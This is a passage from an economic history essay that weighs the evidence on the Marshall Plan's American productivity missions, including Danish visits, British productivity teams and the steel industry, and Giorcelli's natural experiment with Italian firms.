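The management training came largely from Training Within Industry, a scheme that the American government offered free to war contractors between 1940 and 1945. It had three parts. Job Instructions taught supervisors to set a standard procedure for each operation, so that everyone in a shoe factory, for example, would stitch soles the same way. Job Relations covered managing and motivating workers, and Job Methods covered improving existing production processes. A firm could apply all three without buying new machines. Giorcelli reports that the scheme substantially raised the productivity and profits of the American contractors who used it.

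American firms largely dropped the method after the war. The government no longer pressed them to use it, and with most foreign industry in ruins they had little competition. Japanese firms adopted it and kept developing it. *US-Japanese Knowledge Transfer Program in the Aftermath of WWII* (Giorcelli, Higuchi and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces two Japanese practices to it: lean production, the waste-cutting system associated with Toyota, and kaizen, the habit of making continual small improvements. Some three decades later, American companies began to learn these practices from Japan. They could recover the method because Japanese factories were still using it.

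Each participating European country set up a national productivity commission, with senior figures from government, business and labour. Local managers, economists and engineers staffed the productivity centres, while the Americans ran their side from small offices in Paris and Washington. Firms were free to choose the techniques that suited them. Giorcelli considers this freedom the key to the programme's success, because the American model was designed for large companies and many European firms were small. Her explanation is plausible, but she cannot test it because she has no comparison group of firms that had to copy the whole model.

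From 1953 to 1961, Europeans ran part of the productivity drive through a joint body of their own, the European Productivity Agency. It was a semi-autonomous part of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), according to the description of Boel's *The European Productivity Agency and Transatlantic Relations 1953-1961* (2003). The Mutual Security Agency's *European effort for productivity* (1953) collects the agreements that the United States made with the OEEC and with eleven European governments.

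By then American priorities had changed. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States increasingly wanted its allies to rearm. *Americanization* (2004), a study of the technical assistance programme, describes how the programme struggled to reform European business while Washington's military aims kept shifting. The main phase of the missions therefore took place when civilian industry was no longer the chief purpose of American aid.

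### What Danish visitors brought home

Denmark sent about 650 people to the United States, judging by the figures in Bjerrum Fossat's *American Lessons in Mass Production and Mass Consumption* (2018). About a third, 218, were agricultural experts, who typically stayed four to six weeks. Another 81 young farmers worked as interns on American farms for about a year.

Trade unionists also went on the missions. The newspaper *Politiken* printed Danish workers' impressions of America in October 1949, and a book about a union delegation, *America Is Different*, appeared in 1950. Back home, part of the discussion was about who should gain from higher output. In 1951 the employers' journal published a debate on bonus pay and the views of a shop steward. In December 1954 *Arbejderen* ("The Worker") published an article on how to divide the gains from rationalisation.

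Visitors also took an interest in how Americans shopped. Denmark's productivity committee was writing to the American aid mission about self-service by 1952, and a 1953 article in *Arbejderen* called it the modern shop's weapon against high costs. Bjerrum Fossat argues that the Americans wanted Europeans to do more than work harder, and that the missions also promoted an American style of business and consumption. Many Danes found this model of prosperity appealing, but not all did. The heading of a 1955 trade paper article, "Mass production today presupposes mass man", sounds critical.

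These sources show what Danes discussed after the visits, not what they changed at work. Danish unions had their own reasons to argue about bonus pay, and shopkeepers might have copied self-service from a magazine. But the visits let workers see American factories for themselves, so they did not have to rely on their employers' word about how those factories ran.

### What a visit could teach

A visitor could grasp the idea of a self-service shop in an afternoon. Running a productive factory takes much more tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to write down. A manual can state the speed of a conveyor belt much more easily than it can describe how an experienced foreman notices that the line is about to jam.

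The Bureau's own research had shown how much people learn by doing the work. In a wartime study of American aircraft-frame factories, it found that output had risen by 200 percent between the attack on Pearl Harbor and 1944. Much of the increase came from making standard designs in large numbers, but plants also needed less labour for each frame as they gained experience. Production improved by roughly 27 to 35 percent each time the total number of frames a plant had made doubled. Plant layout seemed to matter less, since a factory that built planes on a single line could produce about as much per hour of work as one that first put together separate sections.

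American officials knew that written instructions had limits. The Bureau had produced 48 Factory Performance Reports by 1957, which gave the hours of labour for each product and described a plant's equipment, layout and staffing. European managers could use them to find which of their own departments were slow. According to the introduction, the reports were for manufacturers who already knew how to run a plant and did not "tell a novice in the industry how to establish and operate a plant".

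On a visit, a European engineer could ask why a machine stood where it did, count the people tending it and see what they did when it stopped. A manager who had only read that an American plant needed half as many workers for the same output might suspect a mistake or a difference in the product, but he could hardly do so after counting them himself. If a foreman and a union official had seen the same plant, they could help him persuade the rest of the firm.

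The missions were too short to teach anyone a trade. Visitors spent three days a week in factories for four to six weeks, which comes to 12 to 18 days split between several plants. An experienced shoemaker could notice what American shoemakers did differently in that time, but a clerk could not learn to make shoes. The young Danish farmers, who worked on American farms for a year, were better placed to learn by doing. The United States also sent nearly 15,000 specialists abroad, almost as many as the Europeans who came to America.

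Silberman found that India lacked such a base when he later advised it on industry. He recalled finding nobody in the ministries of industry and planning who could judge which equipment was the most advanced. He also warned the Indians that nobody would learn to make kitchen appliances just from having a supply of sheet metal. The Western European visitors, by contrast, already ran factories and needed to learn how to run them better.

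Some of what the missions taught French managers was already known in France. A manager could have learned useful methods from another French plant, but firms kept those methods secret until the American programme gave competitors a reason to open their plants to each other.

### How many went, and what it cost

The usual totals are about 1,500 tours and 24,000 European visitors, or 16 people per tour. Giorcelli dates them to 1952-58, but they probably cover the whole period from 1948. The International Cooperation Administration, the American aid agency of the late 1950s, counted nearly 19,000 visitors up to March 1957, more than 6,000 of whom had come by the end of 1951. Subtracting those 6,000 from the 24,000 total leaves roughly 18,000 visitors for the main phase, after 1951. Giorcelli and colleagues also report 19,000 managers on 270 trips, but this would mean 70 people per trip, which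 does not fit any description of the teams.

Several authors put the cost of the missions at $300 million. Giorcelli says this is in 2020 dollars and amounts to 1.5 percent of Marshall Plan spending, but Giorcelli and colleagues get the same percentage by comparing $300 million with total American aid of $19.4 billion between 1948 and 1957. That total is in the dollars of the time, so the $300 million must be as well. Wasser and Dolfman add that the United States paid only a third of the $300 million.

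The best source on cost is the International Cooperation Administration's report of May 1958, which Wasser and Dolfman quote. It estimates that the United States spent about $60 million directly on technical assistance between 1948 and 1957. This paid for the study tours, American specialists in Europe and technical information, including more than 35,000 books and periodicals and 3,000 digests of articles. The agency had no complete accounts, but its figure is still well below the $100 million that Wasser and Dolfman's one-third share implies, perhaps because their total includes other kinds of support.

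About $60 million is the safest figure for what the United States spent directly, and $300 million may be a fair total once European contributions are included. Even if the whole $60 million had gone on the 19,000 visitors, that would have been only about $3,200 each. The missions cost very little compared with the $13 billion of Marshall aid, so they did not need a large effect to be worth the money.

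### The claimed gains

The people who ran the programme claimed a very large effect. Silberman's main account is *Marshall Plan productivity assistance* (Silberman, Weiss and Dutz, 1996), which Giorcelli cites for the claim that a significant number of firms raised productivity by 25 percent within a year of a team's return, with almost no new equipment. *Restructuring for productivity*, an earlier World Bank report by Silberman and Charles Weiss, puts the gains at 25 to 50 percent and credits the programme with raising industrial productivity growth in Western Europe from 1 percent a year to 4 percent or more. In the company reports that Giorcelli examined, British, French, German and Italian firms claimed gains of 5 to 10 percent a year.

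Government bodies were just as enthusiastic. In 1958 the French productivity commission reported that productivity growth had risen from 1 percent a year in 1946-51 to 5 or 6 percent in 1952-58, and linked the increase to the study tours. A year earlier it had predicted that the French standard of living could double within 12 to 15 years. That forecast adds little evidence, because anything growing by 5 or 6 percent a year doubles in 12 to 14 years. German officials called technical assistance the "necessary complement" to economic aid, because it could help the economy keep going after the aid ended. Italian officials thought technical assistance had probably helped Italy more than direct aid had.

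The French figure of 1 percent a year for productivity growth before 1952 looks too low. French industrial output rose by 39 percent between 1947 and 1951. At that rate of productivity growth, industry would have needed about a third more labour in four years, which is hard to believe. The commission may have been measuring the whole economy, or something narrower than output per worker. But if productivity grew faster before 1952, the acceleration that the missions might explain was smaller.

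None of these accounts had a comparison group. A firm that sent a manager to America in 1953 might have grown anyway, because demand was rising and it was replacing old machines. Firms that cared about efficiency were also more likely to send someone. Measuring the effect of the visits would have required comparing these firms with similar ones that sent nobody, and no one did so at the time.

Silberman was also far from independent. He had proposed the mass missions and helped to spread them between countries. *Building Capabilities* (Dutz and Silberman, 1994) later proposed a similar programme for Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. His figures may still be right, and he knew the factories better than most later writers, but he had good reason to remember the firms that improved and forget those that did nothing with the report. The national productivity bodies were also reporting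 on their own work.

The strongest evidence comes from Italy, where a study of more than 6,000 firms found lasting gains from the training, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. The results from Japan, which began sending similar teams in 1955, are less encouraging. Giorcelli and colleagues matched 143 large Japanese companies that joined between 1957 and 1966 with 143 others of similar size. By 1966 the participants had about 15 percent more workers and 19 percent higher sales than the non-participants. Their sales per worker were only 4 percent higher, which could be due to chance, and by 1976 were slightly lower than the non-participants'.

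The Japanese companies were listed on the stock exchange and may have had less room to improve than small firms. Companies that didn't take part could have learned the teams' lessons second-hand, which would make the visits look less useful than they were. But ambitious companies may have been more likely both to join a tour and to expand, which would make the visits look more useful than they were. Giorcelli and colleagues call their results suggestive, and the results do not support a general gain of 25 percent.

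### Recovery came first

The missions came too late to explain Europe's return to prewar output, whatever they did for individual firms. Almost all the recipients of Marshall aid had regained their 1938 GDP by 1951, the year before the main phase of the productivity programme began. Most of the earlier visitors had travelled to the United States only in 1950 or 1951, and they then needed time to write their reports and change their factories.

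The missions could have contributed much more to productivity growth after 1952. By Giorcelli's figures, European productivity grew by 0.85 percent a year between 1948 and 1952 and by 3 percent a year between 1952 and 1958, while American growth stayed at about 2.5 percent. The 0.85 percent figure is open to the same doubt as the French one, since European industrial output rose by 14 percent in 1949 alone. If Giorcelli's figures are right, the faster growth added about 13 percent to European productivity over the six years to 1958.

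One-off gains of 25 percent from the missions could account for all of that only if they occurred in firms producing about half of Europe's output. This is conceivable for a programme that aimed to reach every factory with more than fifty workers. But European countries were also opening their markets to each other and buying new machinery in those years, and both would have raised productivity without any visits to America.

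## Britain's productivity teams, 1948-1952

The firms that credited the productivity missions with large gains had no comparison group. Economists who compared whole British industries found no sign that productivity grew faster where a team had visited the United States and reported back. Lack of access cannot explain this, because nearly a thousand British managers, technicians and workers toured American factories between 1948 and 1952, they spoke the language, and Britain received more Marshall aid than any other country.

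### The Anglo-American Council on Productivity

The Anglo-American Council on Productivity, which sent the teams, grew out of American alarm at the state of British factories. Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, helped found it in 1948. Gottwald argues in *The Anglo-American Council on Productivity* (1999) that the British government had little enthusiasm for the idea but feared that refusing would turn Congress against Marshall aid. Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, and the union leader Victor Reuther co-chaired the American section.

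Cripps left the British section to the Federation of British Industries, the British Employers' Confederation and the Trades Union Congress after the employers insisted that the government stay out. *Institutional Stability in Management Practice and Industrial Relations* (Clark, 1999), a study of the section's papers, shows how firmly the employers then took charge. Norman Kipping, the federation's director general and a joint secretary of the section, assured trade associations that the Americans would not interfere. By September 1948 the section had removed industrial relations from its agenda. When it planned productivity conferences in Leicester and Nottingham, it wanted the displays on factory layout and materials handling to feature the best existing British practice, adapted in the light of American experience.

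Employers and unions organised the teams together with the ECA, the American aid agency. Most of the 66 teams represented a single industry, while specialist teams studied subjects that concerned many industries, such as management accounting or the use of pallets. Each team published a report.

### The steel team of 1951

The steel industry was largely inspecting itself. Its team of sixteen included executives, engineers, accountants and supervisors from the main companies, and one representative from each of two unions. The leader, Charles Goodeve, ran the industry's research association, and the secretary came from the British Iron and Steel Federation, the trade association that set steel prices.

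The team left at a politically awkward moment, as Ranieri explains in *The productivity issue in the UK steel industry, 1945-1970*. Britain was Western Europe's largest steel producer. In February 1951 the Labour government had nationalised the steel companies despite the federation's bitter opposition. The Conservatives, who won the election a few months after the team's visit, planned to return them to private owners. Either party could use any criticism of the industry against the other.

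In May and June the team spent five or six weeks visiting the newer steel centres of the South and West, and Bethlehem Steel's large works at Sparrows Point on the East Coast. It compared output per worker at each of three stages in British and American plants using the same kind of technology. The last column below adjusts the team's yearly figures for working hours, since Americans worked 40 hours a week and the British 48.

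| Stage | American output per worker, per year | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnaces, which smelt ore into iron | 3 times British | 3.6 times |
| Open-hearth furnaces, which turn iron and scrap into steel | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Rolling mills, which shape the steel | about 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

The federation had its own index, which showed a smaller gap. Ranieri trusts the team's method because technicians were comparing like with like, but he finds the rolling figures less certain. Those figures also left out wide strip mills, the continuous mills that made sheet steel for cars and cans, where the American lead was greatest. Later estimates put the gap in total factor productivity at about the same size as the gap in output per worker, so Britain was not making up for its low labour productivity by using capital better.

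The team blamed the gap mainly on small works. It calculated that a works had to make between 750,000 and 1 million tons of steel a year for each stage to run efficiently and fit well with the others on one site. The average British works could make less than 350,000. Most of the sixteen main British plants that combined all three stages were badly laid out, and many could not expand because a railway line or other obstacle blocked them. The team therefore wanted the industry to invest in a few good sites, build some new works on open land and close the worst plants. It also noted that building a plant took two or three times as long in Britain as in the United States.

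Some of the other changes the team's findings pointed to needed little money. American firms charged extra for small orders and odd sizes and left such business to warehouses. British firms welcomed small batches, and adjusting them delayed work at the end of the production line. The team recommended changing prices to encourage longer runs. American departments also compared the number of people working each day with a standard number, a practice the team admitted was almost unknown in Britain.

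The team proposed much less on management and labour. It described American job evaluation, which grades each job by what it requires and sets pay accordingly, but thought that Britain had too many separate unions to copy it. It said that British industrial relations were better than American ones. Ranieri suspects that the presence of union members made the team more tactful. The team also recommended almost nothing on recruiting or training managers, although most British steel companies were family firms that employed few graduates outside their laboratories.

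### What British steel did next

The British Productivity Council, successor to the Anglo-American Council, made the main official reply in 1956. It let the Iron and Steel Federation assess its own industry, and the federation rated the industry highly with few figures to support the rating.

The industry acted on some of the advice. It opened a college for steel managers at Ashorne Hill and published tables ranking companies and plants by their accident records. By 1955 the average blast furnace was 30 percent larger than in 1950. But the industry did not concentrate production as the team had advised. Only about 43 percent of British steel in 1957 came from works that met the team's standard. In 1960 eleven or twelve works could make 750,000 tons or more, and the rest could make much less.

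Some steelmakers thought the advice was wrong. Andrew McCance, deputy chairman of the Scottish firm Colvilles, had argued before the team left that British plants were smaller simply because the British industry was smaller. E. T. Sara, a United Steel economist who had been on the team, later argued that its standard should apply only to strip mills. For other products, he thought new works would cost more than patching up existing ones and would be hard to manage. Small works could also survive by making special steels in small batches.

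The federation also pointed out that in 1956 every British steel product was cheaper than its American, German, French or Belgian equivalent. American wages were three times as high as European ones, so American steel could cost more even though each worker produced more. Such differences in wages are a fair reason not to judge an industry by output per worker alone. But British prices were a poor test of efficiency, because the federation held them down through a cartel that also subsidised high-cost producers from the earnings of more efficient ones.

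Later comparisons did not support the federation's position. Between 1955 and 1965 labour productivity in steel rose by 25 percent in Britain, 58 percent in West Germany and 150 percent in Italy and Japan. In 1967 output per steelworker was about 90 tonnes in Britain, 190 in Japan and 210 in the United States. Japan, Italy and West Germany also had smaller markets than the United States, which weakens McCance's argument that a smaller industry must have smaller plants. Ranieri concludes that events proved the team right, and this is largely true of plant size. But the team missed an important trend towards large works on deep-water coasts, even though it had spent time at one, Sparrows Point.

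### The Steel Company of Wales

A British company could learn from America without the Council. The Steel Company of Wales, which built the Abbey Works at Port Talbot, had been sending its own people to America since 1945, according to *Doing it for themselves*, a study based on the company's archives. In 1947 Bill Evans, who ran its steel-melting shop, visited 16 American plants with a detailed questionnaire. He wrote home with answers to urgent questions about brickwork and flooring, and discussed the plans for the new works with American operators. His report ran to more than 200 pages. The company lent it to Goodeve and advised his team on which plants to see.

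The company readily copied American equipment and buildings. It bought an American strip mill, partly with Marshall aid, and changed its building designs to the long, flat-roofed sheds its managers had seen in the United States. It also hired an American engineer to design its furnaces. When he could not come to Wales, the staff built a working model of the whole melting shop to find the quickest way to move materials through it.

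Output rose from 463,000 tons in 1950 to 1,559,000 in 1954, while the workforce grew from 4,863 to 11,051. By those totals, output per worker rose by nearly half. But in 1954 the managers learned that Inland Steel in Chicago, with an older plant, produced 260 tons per worker a year, compared with their own 160.

In 1955 the company sent two managers, Gavin Smellie and Campbell Adamson, to find out why. They spent six weeks at Inland, which ran twice as many open-hearth furnaces as the Abbey Works with fewer than half as many bricklayers. They blamed British management. Nobody in the British industry knew how much of the working day each job took up, so managers had no grounds to refuse a department that asked for more men. Smellie and Adamson wanted job evaluation and stronger foremen. Their chairman, Ernest Lever, recommended that the company destroy the report.

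Lever's managers knew about American methods, and some had considered and disliked them. Fred Cartwright, who ran the steel division, thought Sparrows Point drove its staff "to the limit of human endurance". Steel was selling easily, and a fight over manning could have stopped production. Even giving foremen dust coats, so that workers could recognise them, took careful negotiation. The company did not review its manning thoroughly until the 1960s.

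A firm with enough money could order a new machine, but to change how many people worked on it, managers had to win the workers' agreement or be willing to confront them. Some machines did force firms to change their management. At Shotton in north Wales, a strip mill installed in 1940 tied the stages of production so closely together that the family firm had to create new planning departments and recruit more managers with technical qualifications. But a strip mill could still run with too many workers, as the one at Port Talbot did.

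### What the reports had in common

The steel report put unusual emphasis on the size of works, but its other complaints appeared in many of the 66 reports. According to Clark, the reports generally found that British managers planned production poorly, did not know their unit costs and made little effective use of work study. American firms standardised their products, moved materials around the factory more efficiently and could reorganise work with little opposition from their employees. Several teams also blamed low productivity on agreements to limit competition, a subject the steel report avoided.

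The Council's main conclusion was that productivity would keep rising only if firms invested more in mechanised production, which limited what a visit could achieve by itself. During the programme, the Trades Union Congress likewise argued that Britain could not close the productivity gap without much more capital. It also complained that the British section was directing the teams' findings at top managers without fully conveying what the reports said about mechanisation and training on the shop floor.

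### The comparison between industries

Broadberry and Crafts (1996), in *British economic policy and industrial performance in the early post-war period*, tested, among other things, whether the reports had a measurable effect. They ran regressions on labour productivity growth in British manufacturing industries between 1954 and 1963. According to Crafts's survey of the Marshall Plan, productivity did not grow faster in industries on which the Council had published a report than in the others.

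Productivity grew more slowly in industries where firms fixed prices together and in those where more workers came under local agreements instead of national ones. Broadberry and Crafts used local agreements as a sign that a firm had to bargain with several unions.

The result counts against the claim that study tours commonly raised productivity by 25 percent or more. A gain that large across an industry after 1954 should have been visible in the comparison. The result does not rule out several other possibilities.

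The industries with reports were not chosen at random, which could bias a comparison with the rest. Suppose they would have grown by 2 percent a year without the reports, while the rest grew by 3 percent. If the reports added a full percentage point, both groups would have grown at 3 percent and the comparison would have shown no effect. There is some reason to suspect this bias, since Goodeve's team concentrated on heavy products such as plate, where British steelmakers had been slow to modernise. The bias could also run the other way. If better-run industries were keener to send teams, they should have grown faster even without the reports, and finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the Council's reports did not help.

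The comparison also measures whether an industry had a report, not whether firms acted on it. Steel had one, but most of its output still came from works below the recommended size. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well American methods worked in the British firms that adopted them. Some industries without a report could also learn from the specialist teams or from visits that companies arranged themselves, which would narrow the difference between the two groups.

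The regressions also begin in 1954, so they miss any gains that firms made before then. Even though the result is not statistically significant, the visits may have had a small benefit, which would have been enough to justify their low cost. Crafts's summary gives no margin of error that would rule out such a benefit.

### Why Britain adopted so little

Gottwald holds the owner-managers of Britain's craft-based industries chiefly responsible. He argues that the teams came home with useful ideas, but most firms resented the pressure to apply methods foreign to them. The historians Nick Tiratsoo and Jim Tomlinson also stress managers' indifference or hostility. Lever's response to his own managers' report supports this view. Yet the company had spent ten years studying American plants, so its managers' reluctance was selective. They wanted the technology but avoided the methods that would upset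 their workforce.

Broadberry and Crafts attribute the reluctance to firms' incentives. Weak competition can allow inefficient firms to survive, and a firm that invests in new methods may have to give much of the gain to its workers if unions are strong. Crafts adds that the American programme had no power to remove either obstacle.

There is fairly strong evidence that price-fixing limited competition in British manufacturing. *Competition and Innovation in 1950's Britain* (Broadberry and Crafts, 2000) examines the price agreements that firms had to register under a 1956 law. It classes 37 industries, including iron and steel, as seriously affected by price-fixing. These industries produced 36 percent of manufacturing value added in 1958, while industries with no price-fixing produced only 27 percent. Cartels tended to set prices high enough for their least efficient members to make a normal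 profit, so inefficient plants stayed open.

Symeonidis notes in *Competition, innovation and the use of innovations*, about their closely related work on innovation, that comparing industries at one point in time cannot easily separate cause from effect. For example, firms might fix prices because their industry is doing badly. The 1956 law also made a better test possible, because it intensified price competition in industries that had cartels and left the others unaffected. In *The Effect of Competition on Wages and Productivity*, Symeonidis (2007) could therefore follow both groups from 1954 to 1973. Crafts (2017), in *The Postwar British Productivity Failure*, cites related work by Symeonidis for the finding that the law at first raised productivity growth significantly.

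The evidence against the unions is weaker. Broadberry and Crafts measured local agreements in 1973, ten years after the growth they were trying to explain. Tomlinson and Tiratsoo objected to this and also argued that nearly every industry had several unions. Broadberry and Crafts replied that coverage by local agreements ranged from 14 to 92 percent across industries, and that they knew of no evidence the pattern had changed much. Clark points out that a draft of the Council's 1952 report found no significant inflexibility among workers in the previous four years. A 1951 study found that many employers regarded the rules on which trade could do which job as a normal part of running a factory.

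But employers who never tried to change those rules would have had little resistance to report, so their silence does not show that change would have been easy. A review of 25 later case studies, which Crafts cites, found inefficient use of labour in 23. Management was at fault in 21 of them and restrictive labour practices in 14, so both were at fault in at least 12.

Clark himself gives more weight to Britain's circumstances. Victory had left its employers' associations, unions and bargaining arrangements intact, and after the currency crisis of 1947 the government urgently needed exports. Closing factories to refit them would have cut output just when the country had to earn dollars. Firms instead ran their old plant harder, with much overtime, and industrial output still rose by 25 percent between 1948 and 1951. On this view, the British section did what the country needed at the time.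 This is convincing for the years of the Council, but it explains much less about the later 1950s, when the dollar shortage had eased and British steelmakers were investing heavily in works that were still too small.

British manufacturers could also have good reason to reject methods designed for long production runs, since they sold many varieties of product to scattered overseas customers and a modest home market. Jonathan Zeitlin, a historian of British engineering, emphasises that firms selected and adapted American ideas rather than simply resisting them. His case is stronger for machinery built to order than for steel, where the team had already reduced its recommended size to suit the British market.

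For steel, weak competition seems the best explanation. It let managers put off closures and arguments over manning, which they had good reason to dislike, whether the main obstacle in a given plant was the owner or the union. The teams could show British firms a better way of working but could not put them under pressure to adopt it. British firms' own methods worked well enough to fill their order books, so the firms could do without the American ones.

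## Italy's Productivity Program: firms that took part and firms that were cut

Italy offers a better test of the American visits than Britain does, because the United States cut its budget there after thousands of firms had applied for help. Some firms received it, and others that had been just as eager received nothing. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, followed both groups for up to fifteen years after the help arrived. Firms that sent managers to the United States pulled ahead of the excluded firms, and their lead kept growing. Firms that received only American machines also gained, but their lead stopped growing after about ten years.

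Economists call this a natural experiment, because an event outside the firms' control divided them much as a researcher might by drawing lots. The effect of management is otherwise hard to measure. The American Economic Association's *Upgrading business practices* (2019) points out that a firm that spends nothing on quality control may not know its benefits, or may have calculated that repairing defects is cheaper.

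Comparing Italian firms that applied for American help with firms that didn't would also have been misleading. Applicants had an average of 59 employees, compared with 32 for non-applicants. They were also about 25 percent more productive before the programme began, and far fewer were run by a member of the owning family.

### The budget cut

American and Italian officials planned to try the programme in Lombardy, Veneto, Tuscany, Campania and Sicily before extending it to the whole country. A manufacturer in one of these regions could apply if it had between 10 and 250 employees and was large enough to be legally required to file a balance sheet. Of the 6,065 eligible firms, nearly half made textiles, clothing or leather goods.

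Between January and June 1951, 3,624 firms applied. They could ask for management trips, American machines or both. The reviewing committee turned down only 30, mostly because the forms were incomplete or the firm wanted a machine that was already on sale in Europe.

On 12 December 1951 the United States cut the budget, mainly because the Korean War was taking more of its money, as Giorcelli explains in her 2023 paper. Officials kept the programme in one province in each region: Monza, Vicenza, Pisa, Salerno and Palermo. They never extended it to the rest of the country. The table shows how the cut divided the applicants and excludes the 30 that the committee had rejected.

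| What firms applied for | Inside the five provinces | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Management trips | 146 | 658 |
| American machines | 233 | 945 |
| Both | 386 | 1,226 |

The firms inside the five provinces took part between 1952 and 1958, in the order they had applied. An earlier draft with the same title, Giorcelli (2016), reports that managers spent 8 to 12 weeks in the United States, about twice as long as on the usual tour, and visited five or six plants. They worked beside American managers three days a week and had lessons on other days, largely in the methods of Training Within Industry.

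Firms in the machine group received loans to buy American equipment at 5.5 percent interest, when Italian loans averaged 9 percent. They also sent engineers and technicians to the United States for four to seven weeks to see the machines at work. This group therefore received some instruction too, but in operating equipment, while the managers learned how to run a firm.

### What the comparison assumes

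Giorcelli's method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect = (change in firms inside the five provinces) − (change in similar applicants outside them)

Suppose sales rose by 60 percent at the firms that took part and by 40 percent at the firms that were cut. Giorcelli would attribute only the extra 20 percentage points to the programme, because the firms outside the five provinces show how much sales would have grown in the Italian boom anyway. She compares firms in the same region that had applied for the same kind of help. Firms took part in different years, so she counts from the year each one received its help. For an excluded firm, she counts from the year it would have received help, based on its application date.

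The calculation is sound only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Firms could not have moved or changed their plans to stay in the programme, because they applied before anyone announced the cut. But officials did not choose the five provinces at random; they looked for ones with "the average economic characteristics" of each region, because they wanted a fair trial before a national programme. This is reassuring, because choosing the most promising provinces would have biased the result.

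Giorcelli checked whether the officials had succeeded and found that the five provinces resembled their neighbours in population, employment, war damage, the number of manufacturing firms, and how many of those firms had joined the communist-led strikes of July 1948. These tests are not very demanding, because with only 40 provinces in all, five of them in the programme, a fairly large difference could have passed for chance.

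The evidence on individual firms is better. Giorcelli compared the groups on 27 measures for 1951 and found no statistically significant differences. She also compared their growth from 1946 to 1951. For firms that applied for trips alone, a very imprecise estimate in her online appendix puts productivity growth at 1.4 percentage points a year higher inside the five provinces than outside. If that lead had continued for fifteen years, it would have added more than 20 percent without any programme. But the year-by-year figures show no such lead, and by 1951 the firms inside the five provinces had slightly lost ground since 1946.

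The five provinces had received about as much Marshall aid as their neighbours. A larger share could have favoured them, since Bianchi and Giorcelli found that provinces with larger reconstruction grants did better after 1952. According to Giorcelli, small and medium-sized firms were also not eligible for any other American or Italian programme at the time.

Two findings count against a local boom, in Vicenza or Monza for example, as the cause of the same pattern. A boom should also have helped local firms that had never applied, but Giorcelli found no significant difference between non-applicants inside and outside the five provinces. It also would not easily explain why firms that sent managers kept gaining while firms in the same provinces that bought machines stopped gaining. A boom limited to applicants' industries remains possible, since non-applicants were more often in traditional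 trades, but it would have had to occur in several provinces at once.

### Trips, machines and both

The table gives the gains over excluded applicants in Giorcelli's 2016 draft. Productivity here means total factor productivity.

| Help received | Productivity, first year | Productivity, after 15 years | Sales, after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management trips | 16.5% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| American machines | No clear gain | About 19.5% | 10.4% |
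| Both | 23.1% | 86.5% | 60.0% |

The published figures are lower. Giorcelli's summary of the article in Microeconomic Insights gives the gain from management trips as 15 percent in the first year and 49.3 percent after fifteen years. The revision was larger for machines. The gain from them levelled off at 11.5 percent after ten years, according to a post about the article on Gridium's company blog, *Training from the 1950s worth 3.3% a year*.

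About a third of the gain from the trips therefore came within the first year. The firms that had sent managers then had to grow nearly 2 percent a year faster than the excluded firms to reach a lead of 49 percent. Early gains of this size are plausible. In a modern experiment that Giorcelli cites, large Indian firms that received management consulting raised their productivity by 17 percent in a year.

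Firms with American machines stayed more productive than the excluded firms, but their lead stopped growing. Giorcelli's summary that they ended up "no better off" than firms outside the programme is therefore too harsh. The result is roughly what one would expect from a single purchase, since the average loan was worth less than 15 percent of a firm's capital and competitors could presumably buy similar machines a few years later.

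Giorcelli also finds that trips and machines were complementary, meaning that together they did more than the sum of what each did alone. In the draft, the separate gains of 52.3 and 19.5 percent add up to 71.8 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for firms that received both. But much of the difference is ordinary compounding. A firm that becomes 52.3 percent more productive and then another 19.5 percent more productive has gained 82 percent in total:

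1.523 × 1.195 = 1.82

The extra benefit of combining the two was therefore small by the fifteenth year. It was larger at the start, when firms with only machines gained little and firms with both gained 23 percent.

Comparing the three kinds of help is also less reliable than measuring the effect of each one separately. Firms chose which kind to request, and the budget cut determined only whether they received it. Firms that requested only machines were older and more often family-managed than the others, so they may have gained less from any kind of help. Giorcelli tried to correct for this by matching firms with similar recorded characteristics, but she could not match them on their managers' ambition.

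Fifteen years after the trips, 90 percent of the firms that had sent managers were still in business, compared with 68 percent of the excluded firms. The difference was similar for the other two groups. No participating firm closed during the three years of American follow-up visits, but few excluded firms did either, and most of the gap appeared later.

Giorcelli also looked for the firms in a business database for 2010-13. She found about 2 percent of the excluded firms and a larger share of the participants. For firms that had sent only managers, her figure was 8.1 percent in the draft and 15.1 percent in the published article. That group had only 146 firms, so the difference is about ten firms.

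The excluded firms still operating after fifteen years were probably the better ones, so comparing only survivors makes the programme look less effective than it was. When Giorcelli included firms that had closed along the way, her estimates rose by about a fifth. She also calculated the highest and lowest effects possible given the closures. The range was fairly wide, but the pattern over time was the same.

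Giorcelli's measure of productivity has another weakness. It uses revenue, so a firm that can raise its prices looks more productive even if it makes no more goods. American lessons in branding and advertising may have had this effect. When she adjusted for how far each firm's prices exceeded its costs, the gains were smaller but still grew over time.

### What changed inside the firms

In 1949, American surveyors found that Italian firms didn't train their workers or study how work moved through the plant, and that machines often broke down because nobody maintained them properly. They estimated that plants employed 50 to 400 percent more workers than their output required.

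Many of the practices the managers brought home were simple. According to Gridium, 65 percent of the firms that sent managers began routine maintenance, and 71 percent introduced safety procedures within a year. Time lost to repairs fell by 22.3 percent and injuries by 28.5 percent. Almost all of these firms began tracking their production and orders.

The balance sheets support these reports from the American experts who visited the firms. Before the programme, fewer than 6 percent of firms recorded any spending on worker training or marketing. Among firms that sent managers on the trips, the share rose to more than 70 percent within a year and more than 95 percent within three. It hardly changed among the excluded firms or those that received only machines. Spending on training doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, but it is hard to see why so many firms would have started spending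 then without the trips.

More than 90 percent of the firms that sent managers adopted the American practices within three years, and they were still using them after fifteen. The 918 Italian managers who made the trip were 35 years old on average, and 88 percent of them still worked for the same firm fifteen years later. Those who stayed could therefore correct mistakes and teach new staff long after the Americans had stopped visiting.

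The later gains seem to have come from how the firms used their early success. Higher earnings gave them better access to bank credit, which they used to invest. In the 2016 draft, their investment rates over the fifteen years were 43.5 percent higher than those of excluded firms. Participants were also 29.1 percent more likely to hire managers with a university degree, and they opened more plants. Firms with American machines increased their investment when the machines arrived but not afterwards.

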